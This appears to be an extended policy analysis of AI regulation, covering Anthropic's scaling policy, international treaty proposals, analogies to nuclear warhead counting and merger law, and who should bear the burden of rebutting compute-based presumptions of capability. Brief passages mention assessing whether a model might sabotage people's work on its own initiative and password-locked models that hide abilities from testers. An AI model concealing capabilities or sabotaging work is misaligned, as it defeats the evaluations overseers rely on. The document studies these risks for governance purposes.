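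| Allowance for later improvements | Sixfold buffer and a 1% cost allowance | Judgement that accessible methods are unlikely to close the gap | No fixed allowance |
| If tests can't rule a capability out | No general rule | Anthropic acts as though the model has it | No general rule; Anthropic weighs the evidence in its Risk Report |
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause training | Restrict release and further scaling | Delay only in certain competitive situations |

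Version 3.0 gives no figure for "significantly more capable". Anthropic promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections for models that could help people with basic training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, so the safeguards that began as a provisional measure for Opus 4 are now a lasting commitment. The company still asks for strong arguments that a model is safe, but now as a recommendation for the whole industry that it cannot promise to follow alone. *Section 2*, hugobowne's summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the first model Anthropic assessed under version 3.0, reports that the company put less weight on ruling capabilities in or out and more on overall risk.

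Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that a company that pauses alone may leave the field to less careful competitors. It now promises to delay a highly capable model only while it has a significant lead, or if all competitors with such models can make strong safety cases and Anthropic needs time to match them. The critic thezvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on. The earlier promise was already conditional, though, because the 2024 version allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent ones.

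On 14 May 2025, shortly before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic dropped protection against sophisticated insiders from its ASL-3 security standard. It argued that the danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting around a model's safeguards, not from theft by a few employees. Even if that is right, Anthropic reduced what the presumption required just before first applying it. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, pointed out that the company had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 before it reached ASL-3 and had not publicly done so when it released Opus 4. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated.

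A developer that runs its own tests also has an advantage over any regulator, because it can remove a model's safeguards, fine-tune it and pay for human trials. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven companies and listed such a trial only for Anthropic, although Ho and Berg mention an earlier one at Meta for Llama 3. But developers also have a commercial reason to test too little. Ho and Berg say that outsiders mostly have to take companies' biological evaluations on trust, since even the companies that disclose the most leave out details that seem harmless to publish.

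A company that wrongly treats a harmless model as dangerous is likely to hear about it, because customers notice the blocked requests. If it wrongly clears a dangerous model, nobody may notice until someone misuses it. The four cautious decisions by Anthropic and OpenAI are therefore weak evidence of how well the companies clear models, and the less publicised decision on Sonnet 4 is better evidence.

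Outside review could help, and Anthropic has taken some steps towards it. In a pilot, Anthropic (2025) had METR review its assessment of the risk that Opus 4 might sabotage people's work on its own initiative, although its policy did not yet require that assessment. Version 3.0 of the policy requires outside review only when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information an outside researcher would need, and Anthropic decides whether both conditions are met. Anthropic says that since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review and must approve the choice of reviewers, so management no longer controls the process alone.

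The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to release a model, so a critical review would not by itself stop a release. SB 53 makes a large developer's published framework enforceable, but the developer can lower the framework's standards before a difficult case arises.

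## Presumptions between states: AI treaty proposals and warhead counting

Under the EU AI Act, the Commission decides whether a rebuttal succeeds, and the EU's courts can review its decision. Under a treaty limiting AI, if one government accuses another of training a forbidden model and the other replies with test results, nobody has the power to judge those results unless the treaty creates a body to do it.

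Such a body usually works by consensus, which makes the starting presumption more important. A court must eventually decide, but two governments that can each veto a decision may never reach one. If they don't, the agreement's presumption stays in force.

### A compute limit that tests cannot lift

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most detailed drafts. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. It proposes a treaty led by the United States and China to prevent anyone from building an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

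| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, then written approval from US and Chinese inspectors at the training site |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on a model older than the treaty | Banned, with possible exceptions |

The ban starts at a tenth of the EU's threshold, so it would cover a new training run as large as that of any of the three DeepSeek models described earlier. The count is the actual number of operations or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher, so a developer can't lower its total by using less precise 8-bit arithmetic.

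The treaty would also require owners to keep any cluster of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, in a monitored facility. This would slow any illegal secret training run, because 16 of these chips would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24.

Under this draft, compute mostly determines whether a training run is allowed. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict them before training. The treaty's technical body could test models trained within the limits and use the results to revise the thresholds. It could also pause a run that showed worrying abilities. But a developer could not use a low test score to get permission for a run above the banned compute level.

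The technical body could make exceptions based on purpose, allowing larger runs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director considers safe. It could also presume approval for such runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The draft doesn't specify what evidence an applicant would need.

The treaty also requires the parties to presume that a developer who breaks the compute limits without authorisation is trying to create superintelligence. The draft provides no explicit way to rebut this presumption. Read literally, it might apply even to a weather model trained with 2 × 10^22 FLOP without the inspectors' approval.

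This presumption matters because a government accusing a developer of seeking superintelligence would not have to prove the developer's aim, which would otherwise be the hardest part of its case. If there is credible evidence of activities aimed at superintelligence that break the treaty, any party may take "protective actions", which include sabotage by hacking and, as a last resort, military strikes. These actions must be necessary and proportionate, so a government could hardly justify a strike on a computing centre used for weather forecasting.

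An Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, would settle disputes. An accused government would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. The Council's decisions require consensus, and the effect of a disagreement depends on the question:

- If the US and Chinese inspectors disagree about a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the run can't start.
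- If either country vetoes an exception, the developer can't use it.
- If the Council can't agree that a government broke the treaty, there is apparently no official finding against it, even if that government sits on the Council and cast the blocking vote.

Either country could also block a surprise inspection of its own sites, because such inspections require consensus too. The draft partly makes up for this by letting both countries keep their own intelligence operations and giving them everything the technical body learns. In a deadlock, the accuser would still have to accept the situation or act alone, and the Council would review any such action only afterwards.

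The draft also bans research that would make training more efficient, because better algorithms would otherwise let developers train more capable models within the same compute limit. At the threefold yearly efficiency gain that Scher and colleagues cite, a training run of 10^24 FLOP three years from now would match one of 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP today.

### Inspections backed by chip exports

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge instead uses a compute threshold to trigger a review. A developer planning a training run above about 10^26 FLOP would notify its government and might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe. Operators of nuclear power plants already have to make such cases. If the regulator was not convinced, the run should not go ahead.

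Independent testers would then examine the finished model, and the regulator could use their results to decide whether to allow its release. The testers would also examine models below the threshold before release, so a capable model trained with little compute would not escape scrutiny, as it can under the EU's presumption.

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would set common standards and monitor whether countries followed them. He models it on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. Countries that produce advanced chips would refuse to export large quantities to any state that had not been shown to comply. Governments would thus assess whether a country regulates its developers properly, instead of what a particular model can do.

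In effect, the agreement would treat a country as noncompliant until it showed otherwise. Exporting countries would not need a court to enforce this, because they control the chips and importers need new ones every few years to stay competitive. But the exporters would also have a stake in the outcome. Belfield's proposal has the agency help monitor compliance and lets participating states reassess a country that improves, but it doesn't set out an independent appeal for a country that disputes the finding.

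He also thinks the agency would more likely consist of US allies, without China. If so, it could coordinate rules among friendly governments but could not settle a dispute between the two leading AI powers. It might also take a long time to set up. The IAEA did not agree on a model inspection agreement until the early 1970s, more than a decade after its founding.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that would give an international body more direct control. Developers above a compute threshold would have to undergo audits of their models, security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Compute would again determine which developers are examined, but the institutes would decide individual cases, which Belfield leaves mainly to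 national regulators.

Treaty proposals usually set lower compute limits than existing laws do. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed a flat ban above a threshold, which Scholefield and colleagues give as 10^21 FLOP. They list other proposals with thresholds between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP. A low limit leaves more room for error about capability, but it also catches more harmless models, so the lack of a way to rebut the presumption matters more.

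### Red lines based on capabilities

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which campaigners launched at the United Nations in September 2025, asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for. Its examples include a ban on the uncontrolled release of hacking agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure. The campaign does not endorse any particular red line and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats.

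*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) describes the wider debate on red lines as focused largely on capabilities. Developers would have to show, before a model reaches the market, that it does not have a specified dangerous capability. This version does not use compute, so the presumption would apply to every model within the rule's scope, however small. It would cover capable models that a compute threshold would miss, but it would require many more tests unless regulators used another filter.

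| | MIRI draft | Belfield's proposal | Capability red lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of compute | Decides whether a run may go ahead, apart from exceptions | Opens an inquiry | None |
| Who provides tests | The treaty's technical body | Independent testers, and the developer in its safety case | The developer |
| Who decides | The US and China jointly | National regulators for models, participating states for chip exports | Governments would have to agree |
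| If the decision-makers aren't convinced | The run does not start | The run does not start, or the country gets no advanced chips | The developer can't sell the model |

Suppose a company plans a drug-discovery model called Avocet that needs 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The MIRI draft would ban it unless the technical body granted an exception for medical technology, which either the United States or China could veto. Under Belfield's proposal, the company wouldn't have to notify anyone before training but would have to let outsiders test Avocet before release. Under a red line on chemical weapons, the company would have to show that Avocet could not help make them.

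The red line would be the most relevant criterion here. As MegaSyn showed, a drug-discovery model can also find toxic molecules, so an exception based on medical purpose could let through the capability that worries people. But the red line would be the hardest to apply, because the company and a foreign government could test Avocet differently and get different results.

### START I's fixed numbers

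The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar problem with nuclear missiles. Their satellites could count missile silos and submarines but could not see how many warheads each missile carried. START I, the treaty they signed in 1991, solved this by counting every missile of a given type as carrying the same fixed number of warheads. It allowed each country up to 6,000 warheads, counted this way, on up to 1,600 missiles and bombers.

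The Trident II, an American submarine missile, counted as eight warheads. This count was conclusive for an individual missile, so one that the US Navy loaded with only four warheads still counted as eight, even if the United States let Soviet inspectors look inside.

A government could declare fewer warheads only for a whole type of missile. Its total reductions could not exceed 1,250 warheads at any time, and it could not cut a type's number by more than four. The Soviet SS-N-18, for example, had flown with seven warheads but counted as three. A government could not raise a type's number again after cutting it. If it cut the number by more than two, it generally had to destroy the platform that held the warheads and fit a new one.

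The rule for new missiles resembles a compute threshold more closely. A new type counted as having the largest number of warheads it had carried in a flight test. Many designs also had a minimum, equal to 40% of the weight the missile could deliver divided by the weight of the lightest warhead tested on it. For a missile that could deliver 2,000 kg and whose lightest warhead weighed 150 kg, the minimum was five (800 ÷ 150 = 5.3, rounded down), even if it had been tested with only three.

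This protected against the equivalent of under-elicitation. A government could not get a low warhead count by running undemanding tests, because the missile's physical capacity set a minimum. Training compute could serve the same purpose for AI, but much less reliably, because it is only a crude proxy for capability.

Inspectors could check up to ten times a year that a missile held no more warheads than its assigned number. The two governments also shared data that missiles transmitted during flight tests. A standing commission of both countries handled disputes by agreement. If it could not agree whether the 40% rule covered a fundamentally new design, the missile was counted as carrying the number of warheads in its flight tests, so deadlock favoured the country that had built the missile.

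Bombers had different rules. Each of the first 150 American bombers equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads, though it could carry up to 20. A bomber that carried only bombs or short-range missiles counted as one. The B-2, which can carry 16 nuclear bombs, therefore counted as one warhead. Negotiators did not intend these numbers as estimates. They were more lenient with bombers because bombers take hours to reach their targets and are less useful for a surprise attack.

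### What inspection made possible under New START

New START, which took effect in 2011, counted the warheads each missile actually carried, replacing the earlier fixed number per missile. It still used a fixed number for bombers, one warhead each. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads.

| Weapon | Counted under START I | Counted under New START |
|---|---|---|
| Trident II missile carrying four warheads | 8 | 4 |
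| Submarine with 20 such missiles | 160 | 80 |
| B-52 bomber equipped for up to 20 nuclear cruise missiles | 10 | 1 |
| B-2 bomber that can carry 16 nuclear bombs | 1 | 1 |

Each country could count the other's actual warheads because it could inspect missiles at the other's operating bases up to ten times a year. It could also make another eight inspections a year of weapons that were not deployed. After the inspectors arrived at a base, their hosts told them how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then chose one missile, and the hosts opened it. The hosts could cover the warheads to hide their design, but the inspectors could still count them.

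A few inspections can catch large-scale cheating. Suppose a government declares four warheads on each of 20 missiles, but half of them carry six. A random check has a 50% chance of finding an overloaded missile, and five separate checks have a 97% chance of finding at least one. If only one missile is overloaded, five checks have about a 23% chance of finding it, but that missile adds only two warheads.

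The two countries kept counting each bomber as a fixed number of warheads because bombers do not normally have nuclear weapons on board, so an actual count would usually have been zero. A presumption remained useful where inspectors could look but would learn little about what the weapon could do in wartime.

New START also showed how hard it can be to prove that a capability is gone. The United States said it had converted 56 submarine launch tubes and 41 B-52 bombers so that they could no longer launch nuclear weapons, which removed them from the treaty's totals. Russia objected that it could not confirm the changes were irreversible. The two countries discussed this for years in the treaty's joint commission, apparently without settling it, and neither the commission nor anyone else could impose an answer.

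New START inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them in August 2022. The United States declared Russia in breach in January 2023, and Russia suspended its participation the next month but said it would keep to the treaty's limits. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that a verification procedure may not detect a violation directly, because a country that breaks the rules may refuse to cooperate. Russia's refusal was itself a breach, but it did not show whether Russia had exceeded the warhead limit.

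New START expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. Its expiry ended the legal limits, the duty to exchange data, the right to inspect and the joint commission. Each country can still count the other's missiles by satellite, but it has to assume how many warheads they carry, and a cautious planner will assume close to the maximum. The other country no longer has an agreed way to prove that the number is lower.

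### Where the comparison with AI fails

A model's score on a hacking test depends on how hard the tester tries, and the tester can't know how much they have missed. Warhead counts don't have this problem, because every competent inspector will find four warheads in a missile that holds four.

Missiles can have unused capacity. A Trident II with four warheads, for example, could carry eight. New START did not count this extra capacity, while START I largely did. But the maximum was known, and loading the extra warheads would have taken time and might have been visible. A developer could make a model much more capable inside a data centre without anyone outside noticing, and nobody knows in advance how capable the model could become.

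A small mistake could also matter more in an AI treaty than in warhead counting. Two extra warheads would hardly have changed the balance between countries that each had more than a thousand. An AI red line may concern a single model, so one wrong test result could defeat its purpose. Checking one missile in 20 was enough for New START, but a ban on any model that could help make a pandemic virus would require checking a larger share of models.

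Inspecting a model may also reveal more than inspecting a missile. Covers hid the design of the warheads, but a thorough capability test needs much deeper access. To limit this exposure, the MIRI draft has the treaty's own staff run the tests and does not give governments access to one another's models. Even then, a government that knows an especially good way to bring out a model's hacking skills may not want to share it with a body that includes its rivals.

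Compute is closer to warheads, because a training run has a definite number of operations. But governments can't yet check that number as reliably as inspectors counted warheads. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the tools treaties would need most are the least developed. It cites an estimate that chips that can securely record their own use would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become common enough. Software can already recognise AI training with 95% accuracy in data centres whose owners cooperate, but nobody has systematically tested it against owners who try to disguise the work.

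## Who should bear the burden of rebuttal

A default rule matters most when the decision-maker remains unsure. A treaty body is unsure when governments disagree, and a domestic regulator is unsure when it can't tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or a weak test. The European Commission expects the developer to carry the burden of rebuttal, and Anthropic and OpenAI have sometimes accepted it voluntarily by assuming a model had a capability until their tests ruled it out. A law could instead put the burden on the regulator, divide it between the two, or give the testing to independent evaluators.

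### The case for burdening the developer

The developer has the model, the training records and the staff who know how to get its best performance. A regulator has to first get access and then learn how an unfamiliar system works.

American tax law deals with a similar imbalance. Taxpayers who contest a bill in the tax court must prove their case, even though the government is claiming the money, because they have better access to evidence about their own finances. Hay and Spier (1997) use this example in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* to support a general theory that the burden of proof is a way to keep down the cost of resolving disputes. (By "burden of proof" they mean roughly the burden of production.) In their model, the party with the burden presents evidence only if the evidence supports its position, and the other party presents nothing because it has nothing to gain. The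 cheapest rule therefore depends on how often each side would be right and how much each would have to spend to prove it.

Suppose 100 models exceed a compute threshold and 70 of them are capable. The regulator would spend $3 million to show that a model is capable, and a developer would spend $2 million to show that its model is not. If the regulator bears the burden, it spends $210 million proving its case against the 70 capable models. If developers bear it, only those with the 30 incapable models file evidence, for $60 million. Putting the burden on the regulator would be cheaper only if a developer's proof cost more than $7 million. But if only 30 of the 100 models were capable, the total would be $90 million with the burden on the regulator and $140 million with it on developers, so the regulator should bear it.

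Hay and Spier assume that both sides already know what the evidence shows. That may be true of a tax return, but nobody knows the result of a capability test before running it. If all 100 developers had to test their models, they would spend $200 million, while a regulator testing the same models would spend $300 million. Putting the burden on developers would still cost less, but only because they can run the tests for less.

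Bearing the burden of rebuttal may also make developers more careful. Heim and Koessler say that one function of compute thresholds is to ensure that companies invest enough in understanding the risks of their models. A company that has to prove something about its model will probably study it more thoroughly than one that can wait for the regulator to investigate.

The main objection is that the developer also controls which evidence exists. Hay and Spier set aside the problem of selective evidence by assuming that each side would supply whatever the other left out. But a regulator can't supply results from a test the developer chose not to run.

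### The case for burdening the regulator

Proving that a model can do something is much easier than proving that it can't. If a hacking test flags 50% of capable models and 5% of incapable ones, a positive result is strong evidence because a capable model is ten times as likely as an incapable one to be flagged. A negative result is weak evidence because a capable model is still about half as likely as an incapable one to go unflagged (50% against 95%). A regulator can stop looking once it finds one working attack, but a developer always has more tools, prompts and training methods it could have tried. In the example above, this could easily push the cost of a developer's proof past $7 million.

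Compute may also be too weak a proxy to justify a presumption. Courts often presume facts that are almost always true. Hay and Spier's examples include the presumptions that a letter reached its addressee and that the person who made a will was sane. Most models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP may have been among the most advanced when the EU chose that threshold, but few of the 33 that Epoch AI had identified by mid-2025 still are.

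Civil courts also normally make the accuser prove its case. Hay and Spier justify this partly by assuming that most people obey the law. In their example, 90% of people comply, and the plaintiff's evidence costs 50% more than the defendant's. The plaintiff should still have the burden unless the initial signs of wrongdoing are more than six times as likely when the defendant broke the law as when they complied. This reasoning doesn't transfer well to AI, because developers buy large amounts of compute to make their models capable, whereas most drivers try not to be negligent.

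American administrative law is another obstacle to putting the burden on the developer. The Administrative Procedure Act generally puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a rule or order, unless a statute says otherwise. Sapper argues in *All the Tenacity of Original Sin* that agencies and courts wrongly continue to place the burden of persuasion on defendants. If he is right, a US agency could not use its own regulations to require developers to persuade it that their models lack the relevant capabilities, but Congress could require this by statute.

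If the regulator bore the whole burden, however, a capable model could escape the rules because nobody had tested it. The developer would also have a reason to give the regulator as little access as possible, since a weaker test would improve its chances of escaping the rules.

### How American merger law divides the burden

US courts have divided the burden in merger cases for decades. The Clayton Act prohibits mergers that may substantially lessen competition. A court usually has to predict that effect before the merger happens, much as an AI regulator has to judge a model before anyone misuses it.

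The prediction starts with market concentration, which the agencies measure with the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all the firms' percentage shares. If five firms have 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10% of a market, the index is 2,250, and a merger of the two smallest would raise it to 2,550. The OECD's *The Use of Structural Presumptions in Antitrust* (2024), a note written by the United States, gives the government's position. It cites a case about jarred baby food in which the court relied on guidelines that presumed harm when a merger raised the index by more than 100 points to a level above 1,800. The merger in the example would meet both conditions.

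Under the D.C. Circuit's decision in *U.S. v. Baker Hughes, Inc.* (1990), the government first has to show that a merger would concentrate the market unduly. The firms then have to produce evidence against the presumption that the merger would harm competition. If they succeed, the government must produce further evidence of harm. It has the burden of persuasion throughout.

The case concerned drilling rigs for mining hard rock. A Finnish group wanted to buy a French rival, and the government showed that the purchase would further concentrate the US market. The firms replied that the market shares were misleading because the market was so small. Sellers sold only 22 rigs in 1986, 43 in 1987 and 38 in 1988, so each sale accounted for between 2% and 5% of the market, and one large order could take a firm from last place to first. Buyers were also sophisticated and typically insisted on several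 confidential bids. The government offered no further evidence of harm and lost.

On appeal, the government argued that the firms could rebut the presumption only by clearly showing that new competitors would enter the market quickly and effectively. The D.C. Circuit rejected this, and two of its reasons are relevant to AI. First, firms can rarely obtain evidence of their potential competitors' plans, so the standard would have required "a degree of clairvoyance". A developer would need similar foresight to prove that no future method could bring out a dangerous ability in its model. Second, requiring a "clear showing" would in effect have moved the burden of persuasion to the firms. By the same reasoning, the Commission's requirement that arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question puts more than a burden of production on AI developers.

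The US note quotes the Baker Hughes opinion, under which firms need more evidence to rebut the government's initial case when that case is "more compelling". The Commission's AI guidelines similarly consider how far a model's training compute exceeds the threshold.

Unlike AI regulation, merger law also has a record of what happened after earlier decisions. The US note cites a study of 50 mergers in consumer packaged goods that found average price increases of 1.5%, with larger increases where concentration rose more. It also cites a review of 40 mergers in which concentration thresholds predicted most of the harmful ones. The agencies wrote the note to defend their own approach, but critics can test that approach with similar data. For instance, Wohlleben (2025), in *The Structural Presumption*, found that a presumption based only on the change in the index might detect some price effects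 better than the current US guidelines.

An AI regulator could build a similar record by retesting exempted models later with better methods. If it retested 40 of them after two years and found the dangerous ability in four, it would know that at least 10% of those 40 exemptions had been mistaken.

Two features of merger law would not carry over easily. American agencies have to persuade an independent court, whereas under the EU AI Act the Commission itself decides whether to accept a rebuttal, and a court can only review the decision later. If the Commission had the burden of persuasion, it would have to persuade itself. Mistakes may also be harder to undo with AI models. The drilling-rig firms completed their merger while the appeal was pending, but a court can sometimes order a company to sell a business it has bought. No court can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

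### How much a negative result proves

The choice between these rules depends on how far a negative test result should change a regulator's mind. Suppose that 70% of models above the threshold are capable, and that the test detects 50% of capable models and gives a false positive for 5% of incapable ones. Out of 1,000 models, 350 of the 700 capable models and 285 of the 300 incapable models would test negative. A negative result would therefore lower the probability that a model is capable only from 70% to about 55% (350 out of 635).

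If the detection rate is 95%, the test misses only 35 capable models. There are now 320 negative results, and 11% of them come from capable models. In general, if p is the chance that a model is capable before testing, d is the detection rate and f is the share of incapable models that test positive, the chance that a model with a negative result is capable is

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

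To reduce this chance below 20% in the example, a test needs a detection rate of about 90%.

The 20% line is a choice about which mistakes matter more. Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, argues that the strength of proof the law requires should depend on the consequences of being right and wrong, as in medical treatment. A sensible doctor weighs the benefit of surgery to a patient who has the disease against its harm to one who doesn't, rather than operating whenever the chance of disease exceeds 50%. Higher stakes don't change the best decision if the benefit and harm increase in the same proportion.

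If the legal duties prevent harm worth B when a model is capable and waste C when it isn't, the regulator should exempt the model only if the chance that it is capable is below C / (B + C). This cutoff is 50% when B equals C, which is close to the usual civil standard of proof, and 20% when B is four times C. When B is 19 times C, the cutoff is 5%, and a test would need to detect about 98% of capable models to lower the chance from 70% to 5%.

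Hay and Spier point out that the required level of confidence is a separate choice from who must present the evidence. A law could therefore leave the burden of persuasion with the regulator but require it to show only a 20% chance that the model is capable. US merger law does something similar, since the government has to prove an "appreciable danger" to competition rather than certain harm. In the example, if the regulator had to prove that the model was more likely than not capable, it would lose whenever a test with a detection rate of about 60% or more came back negative, unless it had other evidence. If it had to show only a 20% chance, the developer's test would again need a detection rate of about 90%.

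The starting chance matters as much as the test. The table assumes throughout that 5% of incapable models test positive.

| Chance the model is capable before testing | After a negative result, 50% detection rate | 80% detection rate | 95% detection rate | Detection rate needed to get below 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 83% | 65% | 32% | 98% |
| 70% | 55% | 33% | 11% | 90% |
| 50% | 34% | 17% | 5% | 77% |
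| 30% | 18% | 8% | 2% | 45% |

If a model has a 30% chance of being capable before testing, passing a test that misses half of all capable models is enough to bring that chance below 20%. If the chance starts at 90%, passing a test that detects 95% of capable models is not enough. This supports the sliding scale in merger law. If the rule concerns the most advanced models, a regulator that leaves its threshold unchanged for years should also accept weaker rebuttals over time, because a shrinking share of the models above the threshold will be among the most advanced. This wouldn't apply to a rule about a fixed level of danger.

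The law must also settle whether the compute count still matters once the developer has produced some evidence. *United States v. Jessup* (1st Cir. 1985) concerned a presumption that people charged with serious drug crimes will flee if released before trial. The court held that the presumption shifted only the burden of production, but that judges could still give some weight to Congress's view of the risk after the defendant had produced evidence. If an AI regulator could likewise give weight to the compute count, a negative result on the 50% test would leave a 55% probability that the model is capable. If it had to ignore the compute count and start from the share of all new models that are capable, say 10%, the same result would leave a probability of about 6%.

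### Proving effort instead of absence

Two developers could file the same score of 22 out of 100 on a hacking test where 50 indicates danger. One ran the model once in a plain harness. The other removed its model's safeguards, fine-tuned it on hacking tasks, built good tools for it and allowed many attempts at each problem. If the first developer's testing detects a dangerously capable model 50% of the time and the second's 95%, the first model has a 55% chance of being dangerously capable and the second 11%. The regulator needs proof of the testers' effort to know which case it has.

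A developer can more easily prove how hard it looked for a capability than prove that the capability is absent. It can document which versions it tested, which tools and training methods it used, how many attempts it allowed, what it spent and what it tried without success. It should also have to disclose every relevant test, because otherwise it could run ten and report only the lowest score.

Running more tests helps only if they have different weaknesses. If the tests err independently, four tests with a 50% detection rate together detect about 94% of capable models. They also raise the share of incapable models that test positive at least once from 5% to about 19%. A model that tested negative on all four would have only a 15% chance of being capable. But if all four use the same plain harness and fail because the model loses track of its earlier work, they may miss the same models, and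 the chance will stay close to 55%.

Records of effort don't translate directly into a detection rate, but the password-locked models that Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues built suggest a way to estimate one. A regulator could take models with a known ability, have someone hide it, and count how often the developer's testers recover it. If they recover it in 18 models out of 20, the best estimate of the detection rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. At 68%, a negative result would still leave a 44% chance that the model is capable. For the regulator to be 95% confident that the true rate exceeds 90%, the testers would need to recover the ability in 29 models out of 29.

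Having testers look for abilities that researchers have deliberately hidden in a model would be expensive, and it might overstate the testers' skill, since these abilities could be easier to recover than ones nobody has yet learned to bring out. It could still expose a poor method. A team that recovered only 10 of 20 hidden abilities would have little basis for claiming that its negative results were reliable.

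### How each rule affects the incentive to test hard

Suppose an exemption is worth $10 million to a developer. A weak test costs $200,000 and detects 50% of capable models, while a strong test costs $2 million and detects 95%. Both wrongly flag 5% of incapable models. The table shows the developer's average gain from filing if it already has a good idea of what its model can do.

| What the regulator accepts | Developer's model is incapable | Developer's model is capable |
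|---|---|---|
| Any reasonable test, so the developer uses the weak one | $9.3 million | $4.8 million |
| Only a strong test | $7.5 million | −$1.5 million |

The first row is close to a burden of production, and the second to a burden of persuasion. If a weak test is enough, even developers with capable models gain by filing, because half of those models will pass. They also have a reason not to improve the test. If the regulator accepts only strong tests, developers with capable models lose money on average by filing, while the others still gain. Requiring strong tests therefore discourages filings for capable models before the regulator reads them.

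The strict rule has a drawback when the duties are light. If the exemption were worth only $1 million, no developer would pay $2 million for a strong test, so every model above the threshold would remain covered and the presumption would in practice be conclusive. This is a bigger problem when the duties are heavy and the developer is a small company that can't afford the test.

If the regulator bore the whole burden, the developer would file nothing in either case. It would have no legal reason to test, and a strong result in its own records would only help the regulator.

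Sanchirico's *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens* (2008) seems to count against placing the burden on developers. He finds that when a dispute concerns one party's own conduct, placing the burden of proof on the other party does the most to influence that conduct. A model's capability isn't conduct, but its developer's testing is, so on his view the regulator should have to prove that the testing was careless. Hay and Spier's theory seems to point the other way, because the developer can document its own testing more cheaply than the regulator can.

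The two can be partly reconciled by requiring the developer to hand over a full record of its testing and the regulator to then identify what was missing. The regulator might show, for example, that the developer left out a widely known fine-tuning method, or that a better harness raised the score from 22 to 46. This resembles the division of burdens in merger law, except that the developer must document its testing in detail before the burden returns to the regulator.

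Penalties and spot checks could partly substitute for a heavier burden of proof. According to *On the Optimal Burden of Proof*, the strength of the burden interacts with enforcement levels and the size of sanctions, and stronger deterrence has to be weighed against discouraging harmless activity. In the example above, suppose the regulator accepts the weak test but gives a strong test to one in four exempted models and fines the developer if the model fails. A fine of about $40 million would cancel the $4.8 million average gain for a developer with a capable model. Because the strong test would also wrongly flag 5% of incapable models, the same fine would cost developers of those models about $500,000 each on average. If the regulator retested half the exempted models, a fine of about $20 million would have the same effect.

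A fine for every mistaken exemption would also punish developers that had tested well but missed something. It would be better to fine those that tested poorly or concealed results, and simply end the exemption for the rest.

### Independent evaluators

An independent evaluator could run the tests for both sides. It would have no direct interest in a low score, could use the same methods on models from several companies, and would get better with practice. This would be especially useful under the EU's relative standard, since a developer can't properly test its competitors' models.

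Hay and Spier's theory suggests that having a neutral evaluator test every model above the threshold may cost more than letting developers rebut the presumption. A party with the burden of proof presents evidence only if it has a case, but a neutral investigator must gather it either way. If an evaluator charged $2 million per model and tested all 100 models above the threshold, the cost would be $200 million. If only the 30 developers whose models lack the relevant capabilities had theirs tested at that price, the cost would be $60 million. The difference disappears if developers don't know in advance what the tests will show, and it shrinks if the law requires thorough evaluations of every model anyway.

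Independence also depends on who chooses and pays the evaluator. A company that can hire a different firm next year has some influence over how thorough this year's firm is. The regulator could instead assign evaluators and charge developers a standard fee. Evaluators need the same access as the developer's own staff, including a version of the model without safeguards and permission to fine-tune it. Even METR, which could read GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning, relied partly on scores from OpenAI.

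Having an evaluator run the tests would not remove the need for a default rule. Hay and Spier note that a court that gathers its own evidence doesn't need to assign the task of presenting it, but must still decide how sure it has to be. If an evaluator reports a low score and can't say whether its test detects 50% or 95% of capable models, the chance that the model is capable could be anywhere from 11% to 55%. The law would still have to state whether the duties apply to a model with that result.

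## Whether hybrid thresholds reduce disputes over elicitation

A hybrid threshold starts from a simple number, such as training compute, and lets someone rebut the resulting presumption with other evidence. The table compares the main hybrid thresholds with the California and New York laws, which do not allow rebuttal.

| Case | Proxy | Evidence for rebuttal | Who carries the burden | Standard of proof | Duties in the meantime | Record of disputes |
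|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | Benchmark results and design details | Developer | Arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question | Continue | No publicly known rebuttal |
| Digital Markets Act | Turnover or market value, and user numbers | Evidence that the company fails one of three requirements | Company | "High degree of plausibility" | None during a market investigation; compliance due six months after designation | Ten of 11 known rebuttals succeeded; ByteDance's was still in court in October 2026 |
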